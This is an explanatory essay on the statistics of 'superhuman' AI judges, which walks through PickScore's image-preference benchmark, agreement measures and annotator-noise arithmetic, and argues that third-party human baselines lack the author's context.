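# What "superhuman" agreement with human judges shows when the judges lack the author's context

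## What is compared when an AI is called better than human judges

Many AI systems now work as judges that grade essays, flag abusive posts, rate the answers of other AI systems and predict which of two pictures someone will like. To find out how well such a system judges, researchers have the system and a group of people label the same items, then count how often each matches a reference set of labels. When the system matches more often, its developers tend to call it "superhuman". Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the human side of these comparisons is often run too loosely and documented too poorly to justify the word. The people in the comparison are also often outsiders who did not write the prompt, post or essay and never learned what its writer wanted, a problem that better documentation alone would not fix.

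In *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), real users typed prompts into a web application, such as "Portrait of a giant, fluffy, ninja teddy bear", got two images back and picked the one they preferred. Human annotators and a model then saw the same prompts and images and tried to predict the users' choices. The model scored 70.5%, the annotators 68.0% and random guessing 56.8%. (Random guessing scored above 50% because users and guessers could also call a tie, and calling a tie always earned at least half a point.) The paper describes this result as superhuman, meaning that the model outdid an annotator who is "oblivious to the original user's context, idea, and motivation".

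The author is the person who wrote the prompt, post or answer being judged, and so knows what they meant or wanted by it. The author's own pick is a first-party label, a term from *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), in which people labeled the emotions in their own social media posts. The stranger and the model are both third-party judges, meaning that they label material they did not write. The target label is the one they are both scored against, in this case the author's pick. The human baseline is the strangers' score, 68.0%, which depends on who they were and what they could see.

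The missing context is the facts that affect the label and that the author knew but the strangers could not see. Suppose that 100 authors type the teddy bear prompt and all get the same pair of images. Seventy want a birthday card and pick the cuddly bear on the left, and thirty want a villain for a game and pick the one on the right. A judge who sees only the prompt and the pair cannot tell these authors apart, so the best policy is to answer "left" every time, which scores 70%. This is the ceiling, the best score any predictor could reach with a stated set of information. In general, if p is the probability that the author picks the left image given everything the judge can see, the ceiling is the average, over all items, of whichever is larger, p or 1 − p. Telling the judge what each picture is for would raise the ceiling in this example to nearly 100% without changing anyone's skill.

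It would probably stop short of 100%, because authors waver. Some of them would pick the other bear if the application showed them the same pair next week. This is label noise, the variation that appears when the same person judges the same item again. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow an example from survey research in which someone who watches three hours of television a day may report two hours in one interview and four in another. Retest agreement, which is how often a person repeats their own earlier judgment, measures this wavering. It differs from human–human agreement, which is how often two judges give the same label to the same item, because two people can each be perfectly consistent and still disagree with each other on every picture.

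For a fair comparison, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a testing framework from Google DeepMind, calls for people and AI systems to do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and access to tools. This includes context parity, which means that the model and the human baseline get the same facts about each item. The image contest comes close to context parity, since the stranger and the model both got a prompt and two pictures. But two competitors can have the same information while both lack what the author knew. The missing context limits how well either can do, and neither score shows where that limit is.

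### Measures of agreement

"Matches more often" can mean several things, and the same pair of judges can score well on one measure and poorly on another. One example illustrates three of the four measures. A moderator and a model each label the same 100 posts, and each calls 90 harmless and 10 abusive. They agree that 84 are harmless and 4 are abusive, and they disagree on the other 12.

Accuracy is the share of items on which the judge gives the target label. With the moderator's labels as the target, the model's accuracy is 88%, lower than the 90% a program would get by labeling every item "harmless". Chicco and Jurman (2020) warn in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* that when one class is much larger than the other, accuracy mostly reflects how a judge does on the large class.

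Cohen's kappa takes out the agreement that two judges would reach by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two judges who each say "harmless" 90% of the time, independently and at random, would both say it on 81% of posts and both say "abusive" on 1%, so chance agreement is 82%. The kappa of the moderator and the model is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.33, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The program that labels every post "harmless" gets 0. However, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) point out in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that kappa falls when one label is very common or very rare, even if the judges are no less careful. They advise against comparing kappas across studies except in broad terms.

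A similar correction puts the image contest in proportion. The distance from guessing (56.8%) to a perfect score is 43.2 points. The model covered 13.7 of them and the human annotators 11.2, so roughly 32% and 26% of the way. (This is not strictly kappa, which works out chance agreement from how often each judge uses each label.)

F1 is for cases where one label matters more than the other, usually because it is rare. It combines precision, the share of the judge's "abusive" calls that match the target, with recall, the share of the target's abusive posts that the judge caught:

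F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, the model labelled 10 posts abusive and 4 of those labels match the moderator's, so precision is 0.4. The moderator also labelled 10 posts abusive, and the model found 4 of them, so recall and F1 are also 0.4. The 84 posts that both labelled harmless don't affect these scores. If "harmless" is the class of interest instead, F1 for the same judgments is 0.93, so readers need to know which class an F1 score is for. Li and colleagues use F1 (alongside kappa) for emotions, where an author can tick any of 27 and most posts lack most of them.

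Correlation suits grades and ratings, and measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If one teacher gives four essays 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 3, 4, 5 and 6, the correlation is 1 even though the teachers never give the same essay the same grade. Geijer and colleagues therefore advise against using correlation as a measure of agreement. It may be good enough for someone who only needs the essays in the right order, but not for a pupil who needs a 5 to pass.

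### Four designs

Most comparisons between AI systems and human judges follow one of four designs, which differ in whose label is the target and whose score is the baseline. These choices matter more than which measure is used.

| Design | Target label | Human baseline | Question a researcher can answer with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsiders against the author | The author's own label | Outsiders who judge the same item | Does the model guess the author's label better than strangers do? |
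| 2. One person against a panel | A panel's consensus label | One panel member, or another outsider | Does the model predict the panel's verdict better than one more person would? |
| 3. Ordinary reviewers against a senior one | A senior reviewer's decision | Ordinary reviewers | Does the model reproduce senior decisions more often than the regular staff do? |
| 4. The author against themselves | The author's own label | The same author, asked again | How stable is the author's label, and how near does the model come to that? |

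Developers use "superhuman", or similar terms, for wins in designs 1, 2 and 3. The AI beats a different human in each design, but that human is never the author.

The image contest follows design 1. The authors supplied the target, so a win is a real result about authors. But it doesn't show how the model would do against a friend of the author, or against a stranger whom the author had told about the birthday card.

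Design 2 does not involve the author. The target is a consensus label, which researchers make by combining several judges' labels, usually by majority vote or averaging. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, describe a simpler case that uses several judges but no vote. The makers of SQuAD1.1, a reading test in which each answer is a stretch of text from a given passage, collected at least three workers' answers to each question. They took one answer as the "human prediction" and treated the others as the truth. The human baseline therefore measures agreement between workers, and a model that beats it is better than a typical worker at predicting what other workers will mark.

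*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) shows that, under stated assumptions, a model called better than human judges can also be right more often than they are. The paper distinguishes how often a model matches the pooled human label from how often it matches the true label, which nobody observes. Benchmark builders often conflate the two. Two annotators who are both right must agree, so their rate of agreement is at least the probability that both are right. If one annotator's being right makes the other no less likely to be right, that probability is at least the product of their accuracies. The average annotator's accuracy therefore cannot exceed, roughly, the square root of the average agreement between pairs, so annotators who agree on 81 items in 100 are right, on average, at most about 90% of the time.

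A model's true accuracy is at least as high as its rate of agreement with the pooled label, provided that wherever the pooled label is wrong, the model is more likely to give the right answer than to repeat the panel's mistake. Under that condition, a model that matched the pooled label on 92% of items would be more accurate than the average annotator in the example, subject to some further allowance for sample size.

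That proviso is reasonable when annotators err through haste or misclicks, but it is unlikely to hold when the correct label depends on what the author meant. If a whole panel of strangers takes a dry joke for an insult, a model that reads the same words will probably do the same, and the calculation counts this shared error as accuracy on the model's part. So the proof supports a superhuman claim about labels that anyone could in principle work out from the item alone, but gives little support to a claim about what the author meant.

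Some researchers do not treat any human label as the truth. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, note that when a model and a human coder differ, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the coding rules may allow both readings. They gave human coders and language models the same written instructions, kept the coders from conferring, and compared model–human agreement with human–human agreement. This seems the right approach for political texts that researchers sort into categories they created themselves. When the text's author can be asked, there is a fourth possibility, which is that the model and the human agree on a fair reading of the words but the author meant something else.

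Design 3 is common where an organisation has rules and ranks. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* describes a test like this for content moderation, in which the company compares an AI system's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers" and deploys the system only once it consistently does better than the company's current methods. Senior reviewers are authorities on the policy, but they may misjudge the person who wrote the post if the review screen hides that person's circumstances from them, as it would from junior staff. The test also counts every departure from the senior reviewer's decision as an error, even when the departure is an improvement, so nobody can outscore the senior reviewer.

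Only design 4 puts the author on the human side of the comparison. The notation of Chew and colleagues shows the rationale most clearly. They distinguish tasks with one true label for everybody from tasks where the true label depends on the person. For the second kind, they write person i's true label for item j as μ<sub>ij</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>ij</sub>, where μ<sub>j</sub> is a shared reading of the item and δ<sub>ij</sub> is that person's stable departure from it. A preference between two teddy bears is surely of this kind. Pooling many people's labels recovers the shared reading but averages out the departures, so a consensus label is a poor substitute for the judgment of an author whose taste or purpose is unusual. Asking the same person again preserves the departure while showing how noisy that person's labels are.

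Chew and colleagues analyse data from a design close to this one. Four annotators labelled pairs of sentences by whether the second follows from the first, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later they judged the pooled labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose was whose. Annotators who rejected their own earlier label had contradicted themselves, which could be established without an outside standard. Because the annotators had not written the sentences, the exercise measured the consistency of judges rather than of authors. An author could be tested in much the same way, by being shown the two bears again after a few weeks and asked to pick again. The resulting retest agreement is not itself the ceiling, because both answers contain noise, but without it a score of 70.5% could be most of what was predictable or only a small part of it.

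## An image-preference model that beat human annotators

Kirstain and colleagues ran their image contest as part of a larger project to collect open data on which AI-generated images people prefer and to train a model on it. Companies had large private records of their users' preferences, but outside researchers did not. The team built a web application, recruited users through Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and recorded, with consent, what they typed and which images they chose. They called the dataset Pick-a-Pic and the model PickScore.

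### The data and the model

After each choice, the application kept the winning image and replaced the loser with a new one, until the user changed the prompt. In a pilot, the team also tried showing four images at a time, and two images without a tie option, but two images with a tie option held users' interest better and produced more agreement between raters. Users had to sign in with a Gmail or Discord account, and the team banned those who judged implausibly fast or ran several copies of the application at once.

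The team drew 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, and took one pair of images for each prompt. They used 500 of these pairs as a validation set, for choosing the model's settings, and the other 500 as the test set. Because each user supplied only one prompt, no prolific user could dominate the score. The training set held 583,747 examples from 4,375 users and shared no prompts with the other two sets, so the model could not memorise test prompts. The training data could still include the test users' other prompts, but PickScore never receives a user's identity, so it could not use this overlap directly.

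PickScore started as CLIP-H, an existing model that turns texts and images into lists of numbers (vectors) so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar ones. The score of image y for prompt x is

s(x, y) = E<sub>txt</sub>(x) · E<sub>img</sub>(y) · T

where E<sub>txt</sub>(x) and E<sub>img</sub>(y) are the two vectors, the dot between them is their inner product (multiply matching entries and add up the results), and T is a scaling number that the model learns. Two images' scores then give a predicted probability that the user picks the first:

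p̂<sub>1</sub> = e<sup>s(x, y₁)</sup> / (e<sup>s(x, y₁)</sup> + e<sup>s(x, y₂)</sup>)

If the first image scores one unit higher, p̂<sub>1</sub> is 73%. The user's actual answer becomes a pair of target probabilities: (1, 0) for the first image, (0, 1) for the second and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. Training reduces the distance between the target p and the prediction p̂, measured as

L = Σ p<sub>i</sub> (log p<sub>i</sub> − log p̂<sub>i</sub>)

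For the 73% prediction, this loss is 0.31 if the user picked the first image, 0.12 if they called a tie and 1.31 if they picked the second, so the loss is largest for confident mistakes. The team gave less weight to each example from prompts that had produced many more examples than others. Training took less than an hour on eight graphics processors.

This objective includes no information about the person who chose, so PickScore learns what the application's users tend to prefer for a given prompt, averaged over whatever each of them had in mind.

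### The people it beat

PickScore beat the human annotators by 70.5 to 68.0 on the 500 test pairs, while CLIP-H, before the extra training, scored 60.8. The paper calls the annotators "human experts", but a footnote identifies them as friends and colleagues of its authors. They may have been good at the task, for which there is no obvious profession. But neither the paper nor its appendix reports how many people took part, how many of them judged each pair, what instructions they got or whether they knew the scoring rule. If several people judged each pair, it is also unclear whether 68.0 is the average of their scores or the score of their majority vote.

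Kirstain and colleagues deserve credit for pointing out the annotators' missing context right next to the result. They also sensibly conclude from the low human score that researchers who want to know users' preferences should ask users instead of hiring annotators. They are less careful in the abstract, which states that PickScore "exhibits superhuman performance on the task of predicting human preferences" without mentioning the missing context.

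The model had also been trained on more than half a million choices by users of the same application, whereas the paper mentions no training for the annotators. Two rival models trained on other people's choices did worse on the same test, and neither outscored the annotators. HPS, trained on about 25,000 choices from Stability AI's Discord server, scored 66.7, and ImageReward, trained on rankings by hired annotators, scored 61.1. Kirstain and colleagues leave open whether the cause was the amount of data, the design of the models or a difference between the groups of people.

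### How much 2.5 points can show

A score on 500 pairs depends partly on which pairs the team happened to draw. The standard error of a score p on n items is at most √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 2.0 points for PickScore and 2.1 for the annotators. (Half-points for ties make the true figures slightly smaller.) If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 2.9 points, which is larger than the gap. A 95% interval for the gap would run from the annotators being 3 points better to PickScore being 8 points better.

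The ±0.142 that the paper prints beside PickScore's 70.5 measures only how much the score varied when the team trained the model three times from different random starting points. It leaves out sampling error because all three versions were tested on the same 500 pairs, so the score is less precise than it looks.

Both sides also judged the same pairs, which can make the comparison more precise because hard pairs lower both scores. The precision depends on d, the share of pairs on which one side was right and the other wrong. Ignoring half-points, the standard error of the gap is about √(d/500), so a gap of 2.5 points reaches the usual 5% significance level only if d is below about 8%, or roughly 40 pairs. The annotators' answers would have to match the model's unusually closely. In a similar project with hired annotators, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) found in *ImageReward* that their model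 and an annotator disagreed on about 35% of pairs. At that rate, the standard error would be 2.6 points, and a 2.5-point gap would need more than 2,000 pairs to reach significance. Kirstain and colleagues report no paired test, so their data support the claim that PickScore was about as good as these annotators, and perhaps better.

The scoring of ties may also have favoured the model. A prediction earned one point if it matched the user's answer and half a point if only one of the two was a tie. Suppose a judge assigns probability a to the user having picked the left image, b to the right image and c to a tie. Answering "left" earns a + c/2 on average. Answering "tie" earns c + (a + b)/2, which equals 1/2 + c/2. So "left" is the better answer only if a is more than one half.

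Suppose 45% of users would pick the left image, 15% would pick the right and 40% would call a tie. The left image is more popular than the right, but answering "left" scores 0.65 on average and answering "tie" scores 0.70. PickScore called a tie whenever its two probabilities differed by less than a threshold, which the team set to the value that scored best on the validation pairs. The annotators could also call ties but had no such tuning. A person who picked the better-looking image would lose points on this kind of pair without being any worse at seeing what users like. Over 500 pairs, a gap of 2.5 percentage points is 25 half-points, so the annotators could have closed it by gaining a net half-point on one pair in twenty.

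The tie rule also explains why random guessing scored exactly 56.8. Picking left or right at random scores 50 on average, however many ties there are. Always answering "tie" scores 50 plus half the percentage of ties, which would be 56.8 if 13.6% of users' answers were ties. An older model, which ignores the prompt and predicts only how attractive an image is, also scored exactly 56.8, perhaps because its best threshold made it answer "tie" every time.

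### Attractive images and faithful ones

On validation pairs where PickScore and CLIP-H disagreed, Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often chose the more attractive image, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness to the prompt. They found a similar pattern when each model chose the best of 100 images for each of 100 prompts. The attractiveness model scored PickScore's choice above CLIP-H's for 68.5% of the prompts. But PickScore's choices still reflected the prompt, and CLIP-H scored them as a better match for it than the attractiveness model's choices in 90.5% of cases.

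Favoring the more attractive image is reasonable for a judge who does not know what the picture is for, because good looks help with most purposes. The users in the training data may well have chosen the attractive image more often too. But this preference works against an author with a less common need, such as the one who wants the teddy bear to be a convincing villain. Human raters preferred PickScore's choices to CLIP-H's 71.3% of the time, but these raters were again the paper's expert annotators, not the people who had written the prompts.

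PickScore's small preference for vivid pictures does little harm in a single choice, but it can build up over many when a developer uses the score to steer an image generator. In *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) had a preference model pick the best image from a batch, added noise to it, generated a new batch from the result and repeated this for several rounds. When PickScore did the picking, the images ended up with excessive colour saturation and incoherent content. Ma and colleagues were promoting a rival model, so their result should be read with some caution, but it is consistent with what PickScore's makers had noticed.

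### Newer models with the same information

The rival model, HPSv3, scored 72.8 on the Pick-a-Pic test, compared with PickScore's 70.5. Ma and colleagues did not test any people on it. The identical scores for the older models suggest that they used the same 500 pairs. If so, the 2.3-point improvement is also within sampling error, and even the 4.8-point lead over the original annotators is less than two standard errors when the scores are treated as independent.

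HPSv3 does show that a model can get more information from the prompt and the two images. It uses a much larger vision-language model (one that processes images and text together) than the CLIP-H inside PickScore. When Ma and colleagues trained a CLIP model the same way, it scored 63.9, nine points lower than HPSv3. Neither model had any information about the people who wrote the prompts, so the difference comes from better use of the same material. Neither 70.5 nor the annotators' 68.0 is therefore the ceiling for judges who see only a prompt and two images.

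PickScore did less well on data from outside its own application. In Ma and colleagues' tests it scored 61.6 on ImageReward's data, where two hired annotators agreed with each other 65.3% of the time. It scored 65.6 on their own newer dataset, which includes photographs and the output of more recent generators. It did better, 79.8, on the test set of *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), where two annotators agreed on 78.1% of pairs and a single annotator matched the averaged ranking of several on 85.0%. HPSv3 scored 85.4 there, which could also be called superhuman. However, it was predicting the judgments of a panel of annotators, whereas Pick-a-Pic's labels come from the people who wrote the prompts. A "superhuman" score on one of these datasets is weak evidence of how a model will do on another.

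Researchers still use PickScore widely as a substitute for asking people. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trains an image generator on Pick-a-Pic itself, and *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation* (Kim and Mills, 2026) uses PickScore, HPSv3 and two similar models to measure image quality. Using PickScore in place of people is easier to defend for ranking generators than for choosing a picture for one person, because prompt writers' individual purposes partly average out over thousands of prompts. Kirstain and colleagues ranked 45 generator set-ups by 14,000 real users' choices and again by PickScore's predictions, and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.79.

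*Naïve PAINE* (Kim, Thai and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted PickScores, without any such averaging, to decide which images a generator should produce for a particular user. The paper also reports that average scores vary greatly from prompt to prompt, so a high PickScore may reflect an easy prompt more than a good picture. Comparisons are safest between images made from the same prompt.

### Models that know something about the author

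If outsiders do badly because they lack facts about the author, a model given some of those facts should do better. Four studies of image preferences provide evidence on this. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) trained a model with data on which user made each choice. *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models* (Mo, Ba and colleagues, 2025) gave a model eight of the user's earlier choices. *FERGI* (Feng, Ma and de Sa, 2023) filmed 33 people's faces as they looked at images made from their own prompts. *Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a small personal model to each of 631 Pick-a-Pic users.

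| Study | Extra information about the author | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Identity, linked to past choices | 68.0% | 70.0% |
| Mo and colleagues | Eight past choices | 57.7% | 61.7% |
| Feng and colleagues | Facial reaction to each image | 63.3% | 66.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Personal weights from past choices | 69.5% | 77.1% |

Only the two figures within a row are comparable, because each study used different pairs. The "without" figure comes from PickScore in every row but the last. The second row uses a version of PickScore that Mo and colleagues trained on their own data.

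The gain in the first row probably has little to do with knowing the user. PAL treats each person's taste as a mixture of a few typical tastes, and Chen and colleagues report that it beats PickScore even when it uses a single typical taste and so treats everyone alike. PAL can find differences between users when they are large. When the team tinted the images and gave two artificial groups of users opposite tastes in tint, PAL reached 95.2% and a one-taste model reached 75.4%. In the real choices, PAL found little difference between users' tastes.

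Chen and colleagues suspect that Pick-a-Pic's users are too alike, noting that different users who labelled the same pair in the training data agreed 94% of the time. That figure is hard to reconcile with the annotators' score of 68.0. The application normally made new images for each prompt, so pairs labelled by two users are unusual and may not be typical. In the validation and test data, Chen and colleagues counted more than 2,700 such pairs with no disagreements, which looks more like duplicated records than independent judgments.

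They also warn that about 58% of the untied test pairs in the second, larger release of Pick-a-Pic appear in the data that Kirstain and colleagues used to train and tune PickScore. It scores 74.2% on those pairs and 68.0% (the figure in the table) on the rest.

It is harder to tell what caused Mo and colleagues' four-point gain, since their model is also much larger than PickScore and has a different design. Their human baseline is more useful. Ten people looked at a user's earlier choices, worked out what that user liked and then predicted new choices. They got 57.6% right on 200 cases, against 60.5% for the model. With so few cases, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so this gap is no more reliable than the original one. But chance is 50%, so the human score suggests that a handful of someone's past choices doesn't help a stranger much.

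A facial reaction is a different kind of clue because it is a response to the image the author is judging. Feng and colleagues trained a small network to turn facial movements, such as a lowered brow, into a score. The network predicted 59.4% of the authors' preferences without access to the prompt or the pictures. Adding its score to PickScore's raised accuracy by three points on 3,734 pairs. The participants knew a camera was recording them, which may have made their expressions less natural.

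Bai and colleagues come closest to isolating the value of knowing the person. Their system describes each image by 50 numbers, distilled from about 500 visual attributes such as art style, colour palette and mood. A user's score for an image x made from prompt c is

r<sub>u</sub>(c, x) = λ<sub>u</sub> · s(c, x)

where s(c, x) holds the 50 numbers and λ<sub>u</sub> holds the weights that best explain the user's past choices. They split these weights into λ<sub>u</sub> = G + b<sub>u</sub>, with G common to all users and b<sub>u</sub> particular to one, much as Chew and colleagues split a label into a shared reading and a personal departure. The "without" figure comes from a version in which everyone has the same weights. Personal weights removed a quarter of its errors. They helped users with fewer than 20 past choices as well as those with more than 60, and with 50 test pairs for each of 631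 users, sampling error is far too small to explain the gain.

Some of the gain may not reflect lasting taste, though. The application kept each winning image on the screen for the next round, so consecutive pairs share an image. Bai and colleagues describe setting aside individual pairs for testing, not whole prompts. If they did nothing more to separate the training and test data, the system will sometimes have trained on the same user's verdict, given a moment earlier, on an image in the test pair. It would then be learning what the user wanted from that prompt. This is also knowledge about the author that an outsider lacks, but it would not carry over to the user's next project.

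The team then used the personal weights to steer an image generator. PickScore rated the personalised images above the ordinary ones in only 47.6% of comparisons, as expected of a score that does not depend on the user. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model given ten of the user's recorded choices, picked the personalised images in 63.0%. But GPT-5.5 was also a third party, and the users did not rate the new images.

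## How noisy labels let a model agree with people more than they agree with each other

On the *Human Preference Score v2* test set, HPSv3's rate of agreement with the annotators' averaged ranking was about seven percentage points higher than the rate at which two annotators agreed with each other. A model trained on people's labels can achieve this if it makes fewer slips than they do, because a slip by either of two people can break their agreement.

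Suppose every post in a set has a shared answer, "harmless" or "abusive", which all moderators would give if they never slipped. Each moderator gives the shared answer with probability 0.8, independently of the others. Two moderators agree when both give it or both miss it:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

A model that always gives the shared answer agrees with a moderator whenever that moderator doesn't slip, so 80% of the time.

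More generally, let q be the probability that a judge gives the shared answer and m the probability that the model does. The model's lead over human–human agreement is

[mq + (1 − m)(1 − q)] − [q² + (1 − q)²] = (m − q)(2q − 1)

If judges do better than chance (q above 0.5), the lead is positive exactly when m is greater than q. So under these assumptions, a model that agrees with judges more than they agree with each other gives the shared answer more often than a single judge does. The same arithmetic applies to one person asked twice. An author who reports a settled preference 80% of the time will give the same answer twice 68% of the time, while a model that always gave that preference would match 80% of the author's answers.

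How far a model can exceed the agreement between moderators depends on how the slips are spread across posts. Suppose instead that moderators never slip on 36 posts out of 100 and each toss a coin on the other 64. Two moderators still agree on 68 posts, the 36 clear ones and half of the rest. But no model can agree with a moderator more than 68% of the time, because it can't predict the coin tosses. If judges are interchangeable and agree with each other 68% of the time, the best possible model could agree with a judge anywhere from 68% to 80% of the time.

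The comparison is also misleading if the model is scored against an easier target than the people were. When three of the original moderators vote, the majority gives the shared answer 89.6% of the time. A fourth moderator, no better than the others, agrees with that majority on 0.8 × 0.896 + 0.2 × 0.104, or about 74% of posts. A model as good as one moderator would therefore seem to beat the 68% agreement between two moderators, only because it was scored against a pooled label. On *Human Preference Score v2*, a single annotator matched the averaged ranking almost as often as HPSv3 did, so HPSv3's lead of seven points shrinks to less than half a point.

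*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) documents a similar problem in tests of language models that rate summaries of computer code and descriptions of code changes. Some models had appeared to outperform people on contested items, but when the comparison used a matched human baseline, people did better overall on all three of the paper's benchmarks.

### When the model shares the judges' mistakes

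The arithmetic so far assumes that the model's mistakes are independent of the judges' mistakes. Suppose that 30 of 100 posts are dry jokes that read like insults, and the other 70 are plain posts that mean what they seem to mean. A moderator labels a plain post correctly 90% of the time and a joke only 40% of the time, or 75% overall. Two moderators agree on 82% of the plain posts and 52% of the jokes, or 73% overall.

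A model that takes every post at face value gets the 70 plain posts right and all the jokes wrong, so its accuracy is 70%, lower than a moderator's. Yet it agrees with a moderator on 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 81% of posts, eight points more than moderators agree with each other. Its agreement is high because it always makes the mistake that most moderators make. A bigger panel would make this worse, since its majority vote would take nearly every joke for an insult and the model would match that vote almost perfectly.

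Agreement figures can't distinguish this model from one that is truly more accurate. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), several language models agreed with human annotators at a kappa of about 0.81, while the annotators agreed with each other at 0.80. The paper suggests that the models may either filter out individual errors or miss nuances on which people legitimately differ. The gap of about 0.01 may also be too small to need much explanation.

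### An author who scores "worse than human"

Return to the moderators who find the shared answer 80% of the time, and let the posts' authors label their own posts. Suppose that what an author meant matches the shared reading on 75% of posts, and that authors always report their meaning correctly. An author and a moderator agree when both go with the shared reading or both depart from it:

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

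This is below the 68% agreement between two moderators, so a researcher who treated the author as another rater would score the author as "worse than human" at interpreting their own posts.

| Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Two moderators | 68% |
| Author and moderator | 65% |
| Model and moderator | 80% |
| Model and author | 75% |

The model here always gives the shared reading. It predicts the author's label on 75% of posts, compared with 65% for a moderator, so it would also outperform the moderator if the author's label were the target. It still gets the author's meaning wrong on a quarter of posts. Its answers contain no noise to remove, so these errors come from missing context.

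The author's score depends on how often they share the common reading. By the formula above, any author who departs from it more often than a moderator makes a mistake will score below human–human agreement. An author who writes plainly for a general audience might score well, and one who often uses irony might score very badly, although both know exactly what they meant.

### The belief that human agreement is a ceiling

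Many researchers in language processing have treated agreement between humans as the upper limit on how well a system can perform. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of this idea. They searched the literature and had a professional search service do the same. They quote six papers that assert the limit, some by leading figures in the field, but found none that cited a source for it.

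They also found six papers describing 20 systems that had scored above human–human agreement. The tasks included picking out medical terms in clinical notes, detecting lies in testimony from real trials, and spotting stress errors in German spoken by French speakers. The median human agreement was 0.75, and the median system score was 0.84.

These examples are less clear-cut than the arithmetic because most of the papers compare a system's F1 with an agreement figure for people, which is often a kappa. Boguslav and Cohen defend this comparison for tasks where chance agreement is close to zero, but on other tasks it can make a system appear to lead when it doesn't, because the same labels usually give a higher F1 than kappa. They also argue that the leads are not just luck, because human agreement and system scores rose and fell together across the 20 systems. This argument seems weak, since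 people and systems both do better on easy tasks, so the two would move together even if every lead were luck. Still, even one real lead would show that human agreement is not a strict limit on system scores.

Two of the six quoted papers make the narrower and much more defensible claim that human agreement limits how well researchers can *measure* a system's performance.

People kept believing in a strict limit despite the counterexamples. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) lists later papers, university lectures and online posts that repeat the belief, and *Counting on Consensus* (2026) still describes it as a long-held assumption that language models now challenge. Richie and colleagues set out to refute it with simulations simple enough to show why it fails.

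In their basic simulation, every item has a single number x, drawn from a bell curve around zero. An annotator labels the item "positive" with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

so an item with x = 2 gets a positive label 88% of the time and an item with x = 0 is a toss-up. Two simulated annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training items, and both labelled 100 test items. A simple statistical model (logistic regression) learned from the training labels and then gave each test item its more probable label. Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16. The two annotators followed the same rule, so they could just as well have been one person labelling everything twice, and Richie and colleagues conclude that retest agreement is not a ceiling either.

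They then made the annotators differ in strictness. This lowered human–human agreement but increased the model's lead. A model trained on the labels of a strict annotator and a lenient one learns a threshold between the two, which is closer to each of them than they are to each other. The model's lead here doesn't show that it is more often right, because the simulation has no correct answer apart from the annotators' own standards, and neither annotator holds the model's compromise standard.

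In some runs, the annotators used a second variable that the model lacked. When the model always gave its more probable label, it agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other in 26 of 27 combinations of settings. The exception was the combination in which annotators were very consistent, equally strict and most reliant on the hidden variable. Richie and colleagues chose the settings so that some would favour the model and others the annotators, so little can be concluded from the count. People who share information that the model lacks can therefore agree with each other more than the model agrees with them. The simulations do not cover the case in which the annotators and the model all lack something that an author knows.

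### From agreement to accuracy

In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu and colleagues turn their two limits on accuracy into a test. The test certifies a model as superhuman if L, its rate of agreement with the pooled label, exceeds U, the square root of the annotators' average agreement with each other, by enough to allow for sampling error. For the moderators who agree 68% of the time, U is √0.68, or 0.82, only slightly above their true accuracy of 0.80.

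The proof assumes that a model will not usually repeat the panel's mistakes, and the test can fail badly when it does. In the dry jokes example, moderators agreed on 73% of posts, so U is 0.85. The face-value model matches a large panel almost every time, so L is close to 1. The procedure would therefore certify the model as superhuman, even though its real accuracy is 70% and a moderator's is 75%.

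Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on a task with known answers. Ten online workers looked at 100 images of scattered objects and named the most common colour or shape. Workers were right 83.6% of the time on colours and 54.2% on shapes. When one worker was right, another was slightly more likely to be right (85.0% on colours and 58.6% on shapes), as the limit on people requires. Where the reference label was wrong, the better of two models was right every time on colours and 89.5% of the time on shapes. Both assumptions held. But people miscount forty overlapping objects because counting is tedious, so a program that detects and counts objects wouldn't be expected to make the same mistakes. The test therefore provides little evidence about tasks where words or images mislead people and models in the same way.

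The team then applied the method to two language benchmarks.

| Task | Limit on average human accuracy (U) | Best model's agreement with pooled label (L) | Confidence that the model is superhuman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (SNLI) | 87.9% | 91.9% | 99.99% |
| Is a film-review sentence positive or negative? (SST-2) | 93.9% | 97.1% | 62% |
| The same sentences on a five-step scale (SST-5) | 66.0% | 59.1% | Not certified |

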